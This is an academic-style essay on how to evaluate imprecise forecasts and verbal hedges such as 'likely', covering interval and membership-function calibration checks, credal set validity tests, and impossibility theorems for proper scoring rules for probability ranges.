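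The second column shows that a candid speaker expects a score of 0.5 whatever they believe, so the score also can't distinguish someone who knows a lot from someone who knows little. After Yeh and colleagues recalibrated the means, and before any rewriting, the average scores for their three starting points were 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51. These were much lower than before, which shows that the gross overconfidence had gone, but not that the remaining confidence was informative.

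Yeh and colleagues describe the divergence as a relative measure and a diagnostic tool, not a proper scoring rule or a training objective, and say that evaluators should read it alongside calibration. The example limits the comparisons for which they use the measure, though it doesn't contradict anything they claim to have proved. A system that understates its confidence can rank above one that reports the confidence it has, even if nobody trains on the score. They also count lower values as improvements when choosing between recalibration methods. A fall from 2 to 0.5 is good evidence that a system states fewer errors firmly, but a fall from 0.5 to 0.4 may only mean that it has begun to understate its confidence.

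Disagreement among readers also lowers the penalty, so the score favours vague hedges, while the distribution-based ECE penalises them. For events that happen half the time, replacing "maybe", modelled as Beta(2,2), with a "50 per cent" that everyone reads as 0.5 lowers the ECE from 0.1875 to 0 but raises the faithfulness divergence from 0.44 to 0.5.

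## Checking ranges and membership functions against outcomes

Suppose a language model calls 100 claims "likely" and 62 of them are true. The four invented representations of "likely" from the drug example give an evaluator four different results:

| Representation of "likely" | Comparison with the frequency of 0.62 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate 0.7 | Distance from 0.7 | Gap of 0.08 |
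| Interval 0.6 to 0.85 | Whether 62 lies between 60 and 85 | Pass |
| Trapezoidal membership function | Degree at 0.62, or (0.62 − 0.5)/0.15 | Fit of 0.8 |
| Beta(7,3) | Average distance between the curve and 0.62 | Error of 0.134 |

The last figure is the distribution-based ECE for a model that uses only one hedge. Because the curve's mean is 0.7, the error equals the gap between the mean and the frequency plus a term for the part of the curve below 0.62:

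$$\int_0^1 |s-0.62|\,f(s)\,ds = 0.08 + 2\int_0^{0.62}(0.62-s)\,f(s)\,ds = 0.08 + 2 \times 0.027 = 0.134,$$

where $f(s) = 252s^6(1-s)^2$. If 70 of the claims had been true, the error would still have been 0.112. Most of it therefore comes from the vagueness of the word, and the shortfall of eight claims adds only 0.022.

These results are on different scales, so an evaluator can't conclude that the model did better under one representation than another. The same problem arises in *Coherence and Consistency of Investors' Probability Judgments* (2007), which studied people's forecasts of stock prices. Some forecasts were direct probabilities and others were price ranges, and each kind has its own measure of miscalibration. The same people judged the same stocks in both ways, which at least kept the forecaster and the questions constant.

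### Sampling error with 100 claims

Some of the shortfall may be chance. If a model's "likely" claims are true 70 per cent of the time in the long run, and the claims are independent, it will still get 62 or fewer right out of 100 about 5 per cent of the time. Conversely, a record of 62 out of 100 is compatible with a long-run rate from about 0.52 to 0.71, which is the 95 per cent confidence interval. The four results vary widely over that range:

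| Long-run rate | Point estimate | Interval | Membership function | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | gap of 0.18 | fail | fit of 0.13 | error of 0.197 |
| 0.62 | gap of 0.08 | pass | fit of 0.8 | error of 0.134 |
| 0.71 | gap of 0.01 | pass | fit of 1 | error of 0.112 |

The interval's sharp edges make the test unreliable for long-run rates near 0.6. A model with a rate of exactly 0.6 meets the standard but will fail the test 46 per cent of the time, because it will get fewer than 60 claims right. The test will also pass a model with a rate of 0.55, which is below the standard, 18 per cent of the time.

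Sampling error is larger when claims depend on one another, as when one mistaken belief makes several of a model's answers wrong. If the 100 claims came in 20 sets of five that were always true or false together, the standard error would rise from about 0.05 to 0.10, and a shortfall of eight could easily occur by chance.

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, gives a bound that assumes only that the evaluator draws the claims at random from a fixed collection. At most a share $\exp(-d\varepsilon^2/2)$ of all possible samples of $d$ claims have an average error that exceeds the whole collection's by $\varepsilon$ or more. With 100 claims and a gap of 0.08, that share is 73 per cent, which is too high to be useful. The bound is more useful for larger samples and larger errors. If a forecaster's average error is 0.2 over the whole collection, at most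 0.4 per cent of samples of 500 will have an average error below 0.05.

### Imprecise calibration and the vacuous report

The check on the interval is an instance of what Höltgen calls imprecise calibration, in a definition published in September 2026. Each claim $i$ gets a lower probability $\underline{p}_i$ and an upper probability $\overline{p}_i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if not. The forecasts are imprecisely calibrated if

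$$\sum_i \underline{p}_i \;\le\; \sum_i y_i \;\le\; \sum_i \overline{p}_i.$$

For the 100 "likely" claims, the sums are 60 and 85. The definition also works when the ranges differ from claim to claim.

If a model passes, its users can plan for a best and a worst case. Suppose a user pays 50 cents for each of 100 tickets, and each ticket pays a dollar if its claim is true. The ranges imply a total payout between $60 and $85, so the profit should be between $10 and $35. The actual profit is $12. For a harmful event, such as a drug interaction, the worst case comes from the upper probabilities. Höltgen's general formula always uses the lower probabilities for the lower bound, which is correct only if the event is the better outcome.

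A vacuous report, which gives every claim a range from 0 to 1, always passes. Over 100 claims, the lower ends add up to 0 and the upper ends to 100, and the number of true claims can't fall outside those limits. Höltgen also points this out. Narrower ranges can also be too easy to satisfy. If every claim gets a range from 0.3 to 1, the report passes whenever at least 30 of the 100 claims are true.

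An evaluator therefore has to report the width of the ranges along with the verdict. Suppose one model gives 100 claims a range of 0.6 to 0.85, a second gives them 0.55 to 0.7, and a third gives them 0 to 1. If 62 of the claims are true, all three models pass, but the second model's range is the most informative because its width is only 0.15, compared with 0.25 for the first and 1 for the third.

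An evaluator can also turn a number into a range by adding a margin on each side. Höltgen suggests shrinking the margin as the number of claims grows, because chance matters less in larger samples. For a point estimate of 0.7, a margin of two standard errors is about 0.09 with 100 claims and 0.03 with 1,000. The estimate then passes if 62 of 100 claims are true but fails if 620 of 1,000 are. The margin allows for chance in the evaluation and shouldn't count as imprecision in the speaker's belief.

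### Errors that cancel between groups

A total can hide large errors. Suppose 50 of the 100 claims are about chemistry and 50 about history, and that 48 of the chemistry claims but only 14 of the history claims are true. The total is still 62, but each group should have between 30 and 42.5 true claims, so the model is far too cautious about chemistry and far too confident about history.

This matters when the stakes differ between groups. If tickets pay $10 for each true history claim and $1 for each true chemistry claim, the ranges imply a total payout between $330 and $467.50. The actual payout is 14 × $10 + 48 × $1 = $188. Höltgen therefore requires calibration within each set of events that matter equally to the user.

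A wide range for one hedge can also hide another hedge's failure. In the earlier example of 100 drug questions, the model got 45 of 60 "likely" answers right and 32 of 40 "almost certainly" answers. Suppose "almost certainly" means 0.9 to 1. The model should then get between 72 and 91 of all 100 answers right, and it passes with 77. But at least 36 of the "almost certainly" answers should have been right, so that hedge fails. The total still passes because the range for "likely" is wide enough to offset the shortfall.

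Which groups to test depends on how people use the forecasts. Höltgen gives the example of someone who loses one unit of utility by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and three by leaving it at home on a wet one, and so should carry it whenever the chance of rain is above 0.25. If these losses are the same every day, calibration at each forecast level is enough to show which threshold works best. Likewise, users who face similar stakes each time and decide by the hedge alone need the model to pass the test for each hedge separately. Users who rely on the model more for some topics than for others also need a test for each topic.

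An evaluator can't keep dividing the claims into ever smaller groups. If every possible set of claims counted as a group, one group would contain only the false claims, and any model that gave them a lower probability above 0 would fail. The evaluator must therefore choose the groups without looking at the outcomes. A model can also fail on small groups by chance. If its "likely" claims are true 70 per cent of the time, the share of true claims will fall between 60 and 85 per cent in about 99 per cent of batches of 100, but in only 70 per cent of batches of ten. If the evaluator splits 100 claims into ten such batches, the model will pass in all of them only about 3 per cent of the time. The test for small groups therefore needs a margin for chance, or many more claims.

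### Whether a credal set contains the true distribution

Validity is a stronger standard for credal sets. *A Calibration Test for Evaluating Set-Based Epistemic Uncertainty Representations* (Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues, 2025) defines a set of predictors as valid if, for every case, some weighted average of their predictions equals the true distribution. For the drug question, the true chance of an interaction must lie between 0.6 and 0.85 for this patient, not just on average over many patients.

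One outcome can't show whether a range contains the true chance. If the patient has an interaction, the true chance could have been 0.7, but it could also have been 0.2 or 0.99. An evaluator can toss a coin a thousand times to estimate its bias, but can't observe the same patient again in the same circumstances. Researchers usually have only one outcome per case. Grouping similar cases lets them estimate the average chance in the group, but not how the chance varies within it.

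Whether a single case has a true probability is also debatable. Höltgen argues that every probability depends on which facts a forecaster considers and how they turn those facts into a prediction. Doctors told Angelina Jolie that she had an 87 per cent risk of breast cancer, presumably based on data on women with a particular genetic mutation. Doctors who grouped patients differently could have given her another figure. On this view, validity refers to something that doesn't exist, and forecasters can only be expected to be calibrated on the groups that matter.

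Jürgens and colleagues assume a true distribution and test for calibration because validity requires it. If the set always contains the true distribution, then choosing the right member for each case gives calibrated forecasts. So if an evaluator can show that no choice of members would be calibrated, the set isn't valid.

Passing the test proves much less than failing it. Suppose each of the 100 "likely" claims states a settled fact, such as the capital of a country, so that its true probability is 1 or 0. The range from 0.6 to 0.85 then excludes the true probability of every claim. Yet if 62 of the claims are true, a forecaster who assigned 0.62 to each one would be perfectly calibrated. Jürgens and colleagues give a similar example, in which one predictor always names the first of two classes and the other always names the second. If each class is correct half the time, an even mixture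 of the two predictors is calibrated, and so is a mixture that switches to whichever predictor is right. The set therefore passes, although neither predictor has learned to tell the classes apart.

### Tests for a calibrated mixture

Mortier, Bengs and colleagues (2023) developed the first test of this kind in *On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets*. They call a set of predictors calibrated if at least one weighted average of them, with the same weights for every case, is calibrated. The test searches for the weights with the lowest calibration error. Because even calibrated forecasts show some error in a finite sample, the test also estimates how much to expect. It picks weights at random, draws artificial outcomes as if the resulting mixture were the true distribution, and computes the error. It repeats this 100 times and rejects the set if the lowest error on the real data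 is larger than nearly all the simulated errors.

The researchers applied the test to image and biological data, with ten combinations of dataset and network design. For each combination they trained a deep ensemble, a group of ten neural networks that start from different random weights. The test rejected one of the ten ensembles when applied only to the probability of the predicted class, and six when applied to the probability of every class. It rejected nine of the ten single networks either way.

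A calibrated mixture inside the set doesn't guarantee good forecasts for users. For one deep ensemble on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, the unweighted average of the ten networks had a calibration error of 0.168. The best weighting cut this to 0.015 but lowered accuracy from 83 to 76 per cent. Another set, made by randomly switching off parts of a network, passed the easier test on the same photographs even though its accuracy was only 30 per cent.

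Fixed weights can be too restrictive, because one predictor may do better on some topics and another on others. Suppose predictor A gives chemistry claims a probability of 0.6 and history claims 0.9, and predictor B gives them 0.8 and 0.7 respectively. If 60 per cent of the chemistry claims and 70 per cent of the history claims are true, A is right about chemistry and B is right about history, but no fixed mixture is right about both. The only mixture that gives both topics the same probability gives 0.75, which is too high for both.

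Jürgens and colleagues therefore let the weights vary from case to case. They train a small neural network to choose the weights, then run the test on separate data. Because many different mixtures may be calibrated, the training also rewards accuracy through a proper scoring rule. In simulations where the set contained the truth, the new test's false rejection rate was generally close to the rate the researchers had chosen, while the older test usually rejected too seldom. The new test sometimes exceeded the chosen rate because the learned weights didn't carry over perfectly to new data.

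For real photographs, the test covered 12 combinations of network design, way of building the set and measure of calibration error on each dataset. It rejected the learned mixture in four combinations on CIFAR-10 and eight on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The choice of measure had a large effect on CIFAR-100, where the test rejected all six sets with a measure based on squared differences but only two of them with one based on the logarithmic score. The simple average of the predictors got the same result as the learned mixture in all 24 combinations, so the case-by-case weights made no difference to the verdicts.

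A rejection in these tests is more informative than a pass. A set may pass because it is good, because it is wide, or because the sample was too small to reveal a problem. Neither study tested hedges, but the method would also suit a language model that states a range for each claim. When every claim has the same range, as with the 100 "likely" claims, a fixed mixture is one number for all of them, and the test checks much the same thing as imprecise calibration, with an allowance for chance.

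### Coverage and width

Researchers can measure validity directly if they have an independent estimate of the true distribution. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, 2026) uses datasets in which many people labelled each item. If 70 per cent of the annotators call a blurry animal a cat and 30 per cent a dog, the paper treats those shares as the true distribution. *Coverage* is the proportion of items for which the credal set contains this distribution. *Efficiency* is 1 minus the average width of the probability intervals, so narrower intervals score higher.

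The vacuous report has a coverage of 1 and an efficiency of 0. A single distribution has an efficiency of 1, but it almost never matches the annotators' shares exactly, so its coverage is close to 0. The number of classes also affects efficiency. If an image model gives "cat" and "dog" ranges that are each 0.3 wide and gives eight other classes exactly 0, the average width is 0.06 and the efficiency is 0.94. For a yes-or-no question with a range 0.3 wide, the efficiency is 0.70.

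Hofman and colleagues build their sets by taking one trained model and pushing its probability for a class up and down. They stop when the altered model's *relative likelihood* falls below a threshold. Relative likelihood is the probability the altered model gives to the training data, divided by the probability the best-fitting model gives to them. A looser threshold widens the intervals, so the user can trade coverage against efficiency.

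On CIFAR-10, this method gave a better trade-off at high coverage than a rival based on the same principle, and about the same trade-off at medium coverage. On ChaosNLI, a set of sentence pairs whose relation people often judge differently, the rivals could reach only high or only low coverage, while this method could reach both. It also needs only one trained model, whereas most rivals need several. The rivals were slightly better at recognising unfamiliar images.

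Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, make the width depend on how much evidence there is near the case in question. They give each training example a weight that grows with its similarity to the new case, and the weights add up to the total evidence $e$. If $\hat{p}$ is the weighted frequency among these examples, the set contains every probability $p$ for which

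$$\text{KL}(\hat{p}\,\|\,p) \le \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{e},$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $\alpha$ is the lowest relative likelihood the user will accept.

If the similar examples carry a total weight of 100 and 62 per cent of that weight belongs to true claims, a threshold of 0.5 gives a range from 0.56 to 0.68. With a total weight of 10 and the same frequency, the range widens to 0.43 to 0.78. With the full weight of 100 and a threshold of 0.05, it is 0.50 to 0.73. These ranges reflect imprecision due to limited evidence about a frequency, and they would be the same even if "likely" had a perfectly sharp meaning.

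The annotators' shares are a reasonable stand-in for the truth when the question is how people would label an ambiguous picture. They don't work for the drug question, because the share of people who believe that two drugs interact isn't the chance that they do. For language models, researchers could measure coverage with the bags of coloured balls described earlier. They would know the proportion of red balls in each of a thousand bags, show the model some draws from each, and count how often its stated range contained the true proportion. Coverage and width still don't give a single ranking, because a model with 95 per cent coverage and an average width of 0.4 may be better or worse than one with 80 per cent coverage and an average width of 0.2. Choosing between them requires a rule for how much extra width to accept for a given gain in coverage, and that rule also affects whether a model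 scores best by reporting its range truthfully.

### Calibration scores for membership functions

Psychologists have compared the calibration of words and numbers using people's own membership functions. Wallsten, Budescu and Zwick (1993) asked people how sure they were that statements about geography, demography and history were true. Half the statements were true and half were their false counterparts. Each person answered in numbers in one session and in phrases from a vocabulary they had chosen in another. They also made judgements that the researchers used to derive a membership function for each phrase.

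Zimmer's earlier study had suggested that people are less overconfident when they use words. Wallsten and colleagues found the opposite, although the overall probability scores for words and numbers were almost identical. People also used the middle category more often when answering in numbers. Wallsten and Budescu suggest that "50 per cent" is a safe answer for someone with only a vague opinion, while words let them express a slight leaning. They left out the middle category when they measured overconfidence, so the usual measure may understate how overconfident people are when they answer in numbers.

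Overconfidence can rise with little effect on the Brier score. Suppose half of someone's statements are true. Calling them all "50 per cent" gives an average Brier score of 0.25 and no overconfidence. If the person instead uses a phrase that stands for 0.6, overconfidence rises to 0.1, but the score worsens only slightly, to 0.26.

Such scores require a number for each phrase. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, score imprecise forecasts by first inferring a probability for each one. With a membership function, an evaluator can choose among several ways to get a number or a range, and they lead to different verdicts on the 100 "likely" claims:

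| Rule applied to the trapezoid | Value or range for "likely" | Result with 62 true |
|---|---|---|
| Read off the degree at the observed frequency | none needed | fit of 0.8 |
| Take the middle of the best-fitting probabilities | 0.725 | gap of 0.105 |
| Average all probabilities, weighted by degree | 0.725 | gap of 0.105 |
| Keep probabilities with a degree of at least 0.5 | 0.575 to 0.875 | pass |
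| Keep probabilities with a degree of at least 0.9 | 0.635 to 0.815 | fail |

The second and third rules give the same result only because the trapezoid is symmetrical. If "likely" also fits every probability from 0.8 to 1 perfectly, the middle of the best-fitting probabilities is 0.825 and the weighted average is 0.785, so the gaps become 0.205 and 0.165.

The first rule is the most direct, but its result is easy to misread. A fit of 0.8 doesn't mean that the model is 80 per cent calibrated or has an 80 per cent chance of being calibrated. The figure also depends on the scale of the degrees, so squaring them would change it to 0.64. The rule works only for groups of claims, because a single claim has a frequency of either 0 or 1, and both have a degree of 0 on the trapezoid.

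This rule also favors vague words. A hedge that fits every probability from 0 to 1 perfectly would always score 1, just as the vacuous report always passes the test for intervals. The evaluator therefore needs to report the membership function's width, for example as its area, which is 0.30 for the trapezoid. An overall score also needs a convention for combining hedges. If "likely" has a fit of 0.8 over 90 claims and "almost certainly" has a fit of 0.2 over 10, the average weighted by use is 0.74, but the minimum is 0.2. The evaluator also has to decide whose membership function to use, since a speaker's "likely" and a listener's may differ.

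Research on hedges has not settled these choices. Wallsten and Budescu list several ways to reduce a membership function to one number but leave open which, if any, is best. The calibration studies of language models described earlier use single values or distributions, so they don't provide a standard fuzzy score either.

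## Proofs about rewarding an honest range

Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of a drug interaction is between 0.6 and 0.85 and has no view about where in that range it lies. If she had a single probability, the Brier score would give her a reason to report it honestly. A score that gives her the same reason to report 0.6 to 0.85, rather than a narrower or wider range, is much harder to find.

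### Two scores that fail

One simple idea is to compute the Brier penalty at each end of the range and take the average. If the drugs interact, the penalties at 0.6 and 0.85 are 0.16 and 0.0225, which average 0.091. If they don't, the average is 0.541. But the midpoint, 0.725, has penalties of only 0.076 and 0.526, so the forecaster does better by reporting it whatever happens. For any range with midpoint $m$ and half-width $h$, and an outcome $y$ of 1 or 0,

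$$\frac{(m-h-y)^2+(m+h-y)^2}{2}=(m-y)^2+h^2.$$

The term $h^2$ is a fine for width, and the forecaster can always avoid it by reporting $m$ alone.

The opposite rule scores only the best point in the range. The range from 0.6 to 0.85 then gets a penalty of 0.0225 if the drugs interact and 0.36 if they don't. The vacuous report, from 0 to 1, contains the right answer in both cases, so it always gets the best possible penalty of 0.

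Scoring a range by a weighted average of its best and worst points doesn't help. For either outcome, one end of the range is the best point and the other is the worst, so averaging the scores of the two ends gives each point a weight of one half. If the worst point instead gets a weight of one quarter, someone who is certain that a coin is fair gets a penalty of 0.25 for reporting 0.5, but only 0.75 × 0.0625 + 0.25 × 0.5625 = 0.1875 for reporting 0.25 to 0.75. Any weight below one half rewards people for some ranges that are wider than they believe, and a weight of one half or more penalizes them for reporting an honest range.

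Konek (2023), in *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts*, describes a score that researchers used in practice, to rank forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths. The *interval score* for a range from $l$ to $u$ and an outcome $x$ is

$$(u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-x,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(x-u,0).$$

The interval score penalizes a range for its width and for any distance by which the outcome falls outside it. With $\alpha = 0.2$, a forecaster with a probability distribution over the number of cases does best by reporting its 10th and 90th percentiles. The score fails to reward an honest range when $x$ is a yes-or-no outcome and the range is one of probabilities. A forecaster who puts the chance of an interaction at 0.7 expects a penalty of 3.1 for reporting 0.6 to 0.85, because the outcome is always 0 or 1 and so always falls outside that range, but a penalty of only 1 for the vacuous report of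 0 to 1.

### The impossibility theorem

Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no continuous, real-valued score is strictly proper for lower and upper probabilities. A real-valued score is a single-number penalty, and a continuous one changes only slightly when the ends of the range do. A score is strictly proper if the forecaster's honest range is always the single best report.

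In *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016) prove a slightly more general version of the 2012 result. They assume that the penalty depends only on the report and on whether the claim is true. They also assume that a forecaster who finds one report acceptable must accept any other report that does at least as well whether the claim is true or false. Unlike the 2012 proof, theirs doesn't require forecasters with exact probabilities to maximise their expected score.

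Suppose a score gave two different ranges, A and B, the same penalty when the claim is true. One of them, say A, must do at least as well as the other when the claim is false. A forecaster who believes B could then report A and do no worse in either case, so honesty would not be the only best policy. A strictly proper score must therefore give every range a different penalty when the claim is true.

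A continuous score can't give every range a different penalty. Each range has two ends, so the ranges fill a region of the plane, with the lower end on one axis and the upper end on the other. On any closed loop in this region, the penalty is lowest at one point and highest at another, and two routes connect those points. A continuous penalty passes through every intermediate value on both routes, so two different ranges share a penalty. Single probabilities don't have this problem because they lie on a line, which contains no loops.

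Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler show that a strictly proper score can't be continuous throughout any region of ranges, however small, so allowing the score to jump in a few places doesn't solve the problem. Allowing infinite penalties doesn't help either. The same argument rules out a continuous, strictly proper score for trapezoidal membership functions, since a trapezoid's four adjustable corners leave even more room for loops.

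### Scores that treat a range as a single number

A weaker requirement is that the honest range be one of the best reports, though not necessarily the only one. Some scores meet this requirement, but Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler prove that every reasonable one gives a range the same penalty as one particular probability inside it. A reasonable score here is continuous and gives one range a lower penalty than another if all its points are closer to the truth. Adding points further from the truth must never lower the penalty, and adding closer points must never raise it. Finally, no honest report may do worse than another both when the event happens and when it doesn't.

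To avoid the problems of the two failed scores, a score must give each range the same penalty as a single exact number, and that number must be the same whether the claim is true or false. When the score is the average of the penalties at the two ends, the range from 0.6 to 0.85 has the same penalty as 0.698 if the claim is true and as 0.736 if it is false. Any exact number between those two, such as 0.7, has a lower penalty than the range in both cases. When the worst point has a weight of one quarter, the range from 0.25 to 0.75 has the same penalty as 0.567 if the claim is true and as 0.433 if it is false. The range then has a lower penalty than every exact number between those two, in both cases.

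Scoring a range by its midpoint satisfies all the conditions. It gives the vacuous report, 0 to 1, the same penalty as 0.5, so a forecaster who knows nothing about a coin has no more reason to report the full range than to report 0.5.

Schoenfield (2017) reaches a similar result from different assumptions in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*. Schoenfield assumes that accuracy is a number between 0 and 1, that it varies continuously for exact probabilities, and that no belief made up of genuine probabilities is dominated. One belief dominates another if it is more accurate in at least one case and at least as accurate in all the others. Schoenfield proves that for every imprecise belief about whether a coin will land heads, some exact probability is at least as accurate whichever way the coin lands.

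### Whether imprecise belief is irrational

Schoenfield applies this to a coin whose chance of heads is known only to lie between 0.05 and 0.95. The philosopher James Joyce argues that such evidence requires a belief covering the whole range. He also holds that all rules of rational belief ultimately serve accuracy. Schoenfield's result puts these two views in conflict, because accuracy can't require a range if some exact number is guaranteed to be at least as accurate.

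The argument doesn't show that imprecise belief is irrational, since one can give up the idea that accuracy explains every rule of rational belief. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, who give it up, compare a historian who knows that President Chester Arthur wore mutton chops with someone who believes that all 19th-century presidents did. Both are equally accurate about Arthur, but the historian has better evidence. Similarly, they argue, an exact 0.5 can reflect many tosses of a coin, while a range from 0 to 1 reflects having seen none. Their reply is convincing, because such a difference in evidence may matter for what someone should believe even though the theorems show that a penalty computed from one outcome can't reveal it.

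If a range and an exact number are equally accurate, however, accuracy gives a person no reason to avoid switching back and forth between them without new evidence. In *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*, Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield count this against the standard accuracy-based approaches. On their alternative, moving arbitrarily from an exact belief to an imprecise one is always irrational, though the reverse can be rational.

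Joyce responds by denying that the inaccuracy of an imprecise belief is a single number. The penalty could instead be a range. For a report of 0.6 to 0.85, it would run from 0.0225 to 0.16 if the drugs interact. The midpoint's penalty of 0.076 falls inside that range, so neither report is clearly better. The theorem would not apply to such penalties, but an evaluator would often be unable to rank two forecasters.

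Seidenfeld and colleagues also give up scoring with a single number. Their lexicographic score ranks reports by one criterion, uses a second only to break ties, and is strictly proper for a single event. Konek objects on practical grounds that standard software for training neural networks has to calculate how a small change in the output changes the penalty, which requires the penalty to be an ordinary number that varies smoothly.

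### Weighing losing bets against missed ones

Konek keeps the penalty a single number and gives up strict propriety. The penalty adds up a forecaster's type 1 errors, which are accepting bets that lose, and type 2 errors, which are failing to accept bets that win.

Konek allows for bets of every kind, but a simple version with tickets shows how this works. Each ticket pays a dollar if the drugs interact, and there is one at every price from 0 to 1. A forecaster with a range from $l$ to $u$ buys the tickets priced below $l$, sells those above $u$ and declines the rest. If the drugs interact, each sale at price $t$ loses $1-t$, and each ticket the forecaster failed to buy would have gained $1-t$. Let $\lambda$ be the weight on losing bets and $\gamma$ the weight on missed ones. Adding up over all prices gives penalties of

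$$\frac{\lambda(1-u)^2+\gamma(1-l)^2}{2} \ \text{if they interact}, \qquad \frac{\lambda l^2+\gamma u^2}{2} \ \text{if not}.$$

With both weights equal to 1, this is the average of the Brier penalties at the two ends. Exact numbers also do best if missed bets count for more than losing ones. If losing bets count $r$ times as much as missed ones, with $r$ above 1, some ranges become undominated, meaning no other report does at least as well in both cases and better in one. These are the ranges whose upper odds are $r^2$ times their lower odds, where a probability $p$ has odds $p/(1-p)$. The odds for 0.6 and 0.85 are 1.5 and about 5.7, a ratio of about 3.8, so the range from 0.6 to 0.85 is undominated when $r$ is about 1.94.

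The same weights then penalize forecasters whose beliefs are more or less precise. With $r = 2$, someone who is certain that the chance is 0.7 scores best by reporting a range of 0.54 to 0.82. The width of that range reflects the evaluator's choice of $r$, not the forecaster's belief.

Konek aims for something weaker than strict propriety. For every coherent imprecise belief, there should be some score under which it is undominated and every incoherent report is dominated. (Being coherent means, among other things, never accepting a bet that is sure to lose.) For events with three possible outcomes, Konek constructs a score for each belief in a broad class and proves that the belief is undominated under that score. The claim that the score also makes every incoherent report dominated depends on two conjectures.

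Konek accepts that forecasters will sometimes have a reason to report something other than their belief, and thinks this can be useful. An overcautious expert may give more helpful advice if the score encourages a narrower range, and public health officials may want experts to be more careful than they would otherwise be. In *IP Scoring Rules* (2019), Konek had argued that impossibility results shouldn't discourage work on such scores. Encouraging forecasters to adjust their reports is reasonable when the evaluator wants good advice and knows which way the forecaster errs, but it doesn't help someone who wants to find out how unsettled the forecaster's belief is.

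### How a forecaster chooses between reports

A forecaster with an imprecise belief often can't rank two reports, because one has the better expected score under some probabilities in the range and the other under the rest. The forecaster's report therefore depends on a decision rule as well as the score. Similarly, *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence* finds that only some combinations of accuracy measure and decision rule support having imprecise beliefs.

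*Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2025) uses this dependence to recover a range from an ordinary proper score. Suppose the forecaster accepts any number that has the best expected score under at least one probability in the range. With the Brier score, the acceptable numbers are exactly those from 0.6 to 0.85, so the evaluator can ask for all of them. But the Brier score applies to only one number at a time and gives the forecaster no reason to list every acceptable number.

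A forecaster who wants to minimize the worst-case expected penalty reports a single number instead. Under the Brier score, this is the number in the range closest to 0.5, here 0.6. Reporting 0.6 gives an expected penalty of at most 0.24, compared with up to 0.256 for the midpoint. The best number also depends on the scoring rule. For a range from 0.3 to 0.7, it is 0.5 under the Brier score and about 0.58 under another strictly proper rule in the paper.

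### Scores tied to decisions

Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, argue that evaluating an imprecise forecast requires knowing what it is for and where the data come from. In their system, the user of a forecast picks the action whose highest expected loss across the reported range is smallest. The forecast's penalty is the loss that action actually causes. The evaluator then averages the penalty under each probability that the data might follow, and judges the forecast by the highest average.

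The data they mainly have in mind come from groups with different chances. Suppose the rate of interaction varies between hospitals from 0.6 to 0.85, and a doctor has to choose between a risky option and a safe one. The table gives the average cost in the worst hospital for three such decisions, each with invented costs:

| Report | Risky option costs 10 if the drugs interact, safe option costs 8 | Risky option costs 10 if they don't interact, safe option costs 3 | Risky option costs 10 if they interact, safe option costs 9 |
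|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.85 | 8 | 3 | 8.5 |
| 0.6 | 8.5 | 3 | 8.5 |
| 0.725 | 8.5 | 4 | 8.5 |
| 0.85 | 8 | 4 | 8.5 |
| 0 to 1 | 8 | 3 | 9 |

In the first decision, a doctor who hears "0.6 to 0.85" sees that the risky option's average loss could be as high as 8.5, so she chooses the safe option. If she hears "0.725" instead, she expects an average loss of 7.25 and takes the risky option, but in the worst hospital the average loss is 8.5.

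In each column, at least one other report does as well as the honest range, so a forecaster who knows which decision the doctor faces doesn't need to be honest. But of the reports in the table, only the honest range has the lowest loss in all three columns. No single number could achieve this, because it would have to be at least 0.8 for the first decision and at most 0.7 for the second. Fröhlich and Williamson similarly conclude that forecasts may need to be imprecise when the forecaster doesn't know the user's losses in advance. Nearby ranges, such as 0.65 to 0.84, would do equally well here, and separating them from the honest one would require more decisions with different losses.

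They also find that the best-scoring forecast need not be calibrated, whereas with exact probabilities it is. In the first column, for example, an exact 0.85 scores no worse than the honest range, although it is far too high for a hospital where the rate is 0.6. A good score therefore doesn't show that the reported probabilities match the actual rates.

This approach gives ranges a clear purpose, but it depends on users always preparing for the worst. In the hospital example, the range also describes real differences between groups rather than the unsettled belief of a forecaster who knows too little about a single patient.

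### Announcing a random choice

*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) starts from another impossibility theorem. It calls a score proper if the honest range has at least as good an expected score as any other report under every probability in that range. If a forecaster is certain the probability is 0.7, reporting "0.7" must then do at least as well as the vacuous report, which is the full range from 0 to 1. But if a forecaster has no idea, the vacuous report must do at least as well as "0.7" under every probability, including 0.7. The two reports therefore have the same expected score when the probability is 0.7. The same argument applies to every exact probability, so a forecaster who knows the probability can't expect a better score by reporting it than by giving the vacuous report. Singh and colleagues prove that the score has to be the same for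 all reports.

One proposal is to resolve the forecaster's indecision by having the decision-maker explain how they will use the range. Suppose the decision-maker announces that they will act on the midpoint, and pays the forecaster a share of the benefit. The forecaster can then rank all reports by expected payment, calculated at the midpoint of the range they believe. But reports of 0.6 to 0.85, 0.7 to 0.75 and exactly 0.725 all have the same midpoint, so they lead to the same action and payment.

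The decision-maker announces a set of possible rules and the probability of using each one, then draws a rule only after seeing the report. For a yes-or-no event, each rule can be a weighted average of the two ends of the reported range. Singh and colleagues prove that an honest report is then the only best one, provided that every weighting has some chance of being drawn and each exact probability leads to a different best action.

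Suppose the decision-maker tosses a coin to choose between the lower and upper ends of the report, and the forecaster receives the Brier penalty at the chosen end. The forecaster judges a report by the same rule, treating the chance of an interaction as 0.6 if the coin selects the lower end and 0.85 if it selects the upper end. The best lower end is then 0.6 and the best upper end is 0.85. This honest range has an expected penalty of 0.184, compared with 0.199 for the midpoint and 0.375 for the vacuous report.

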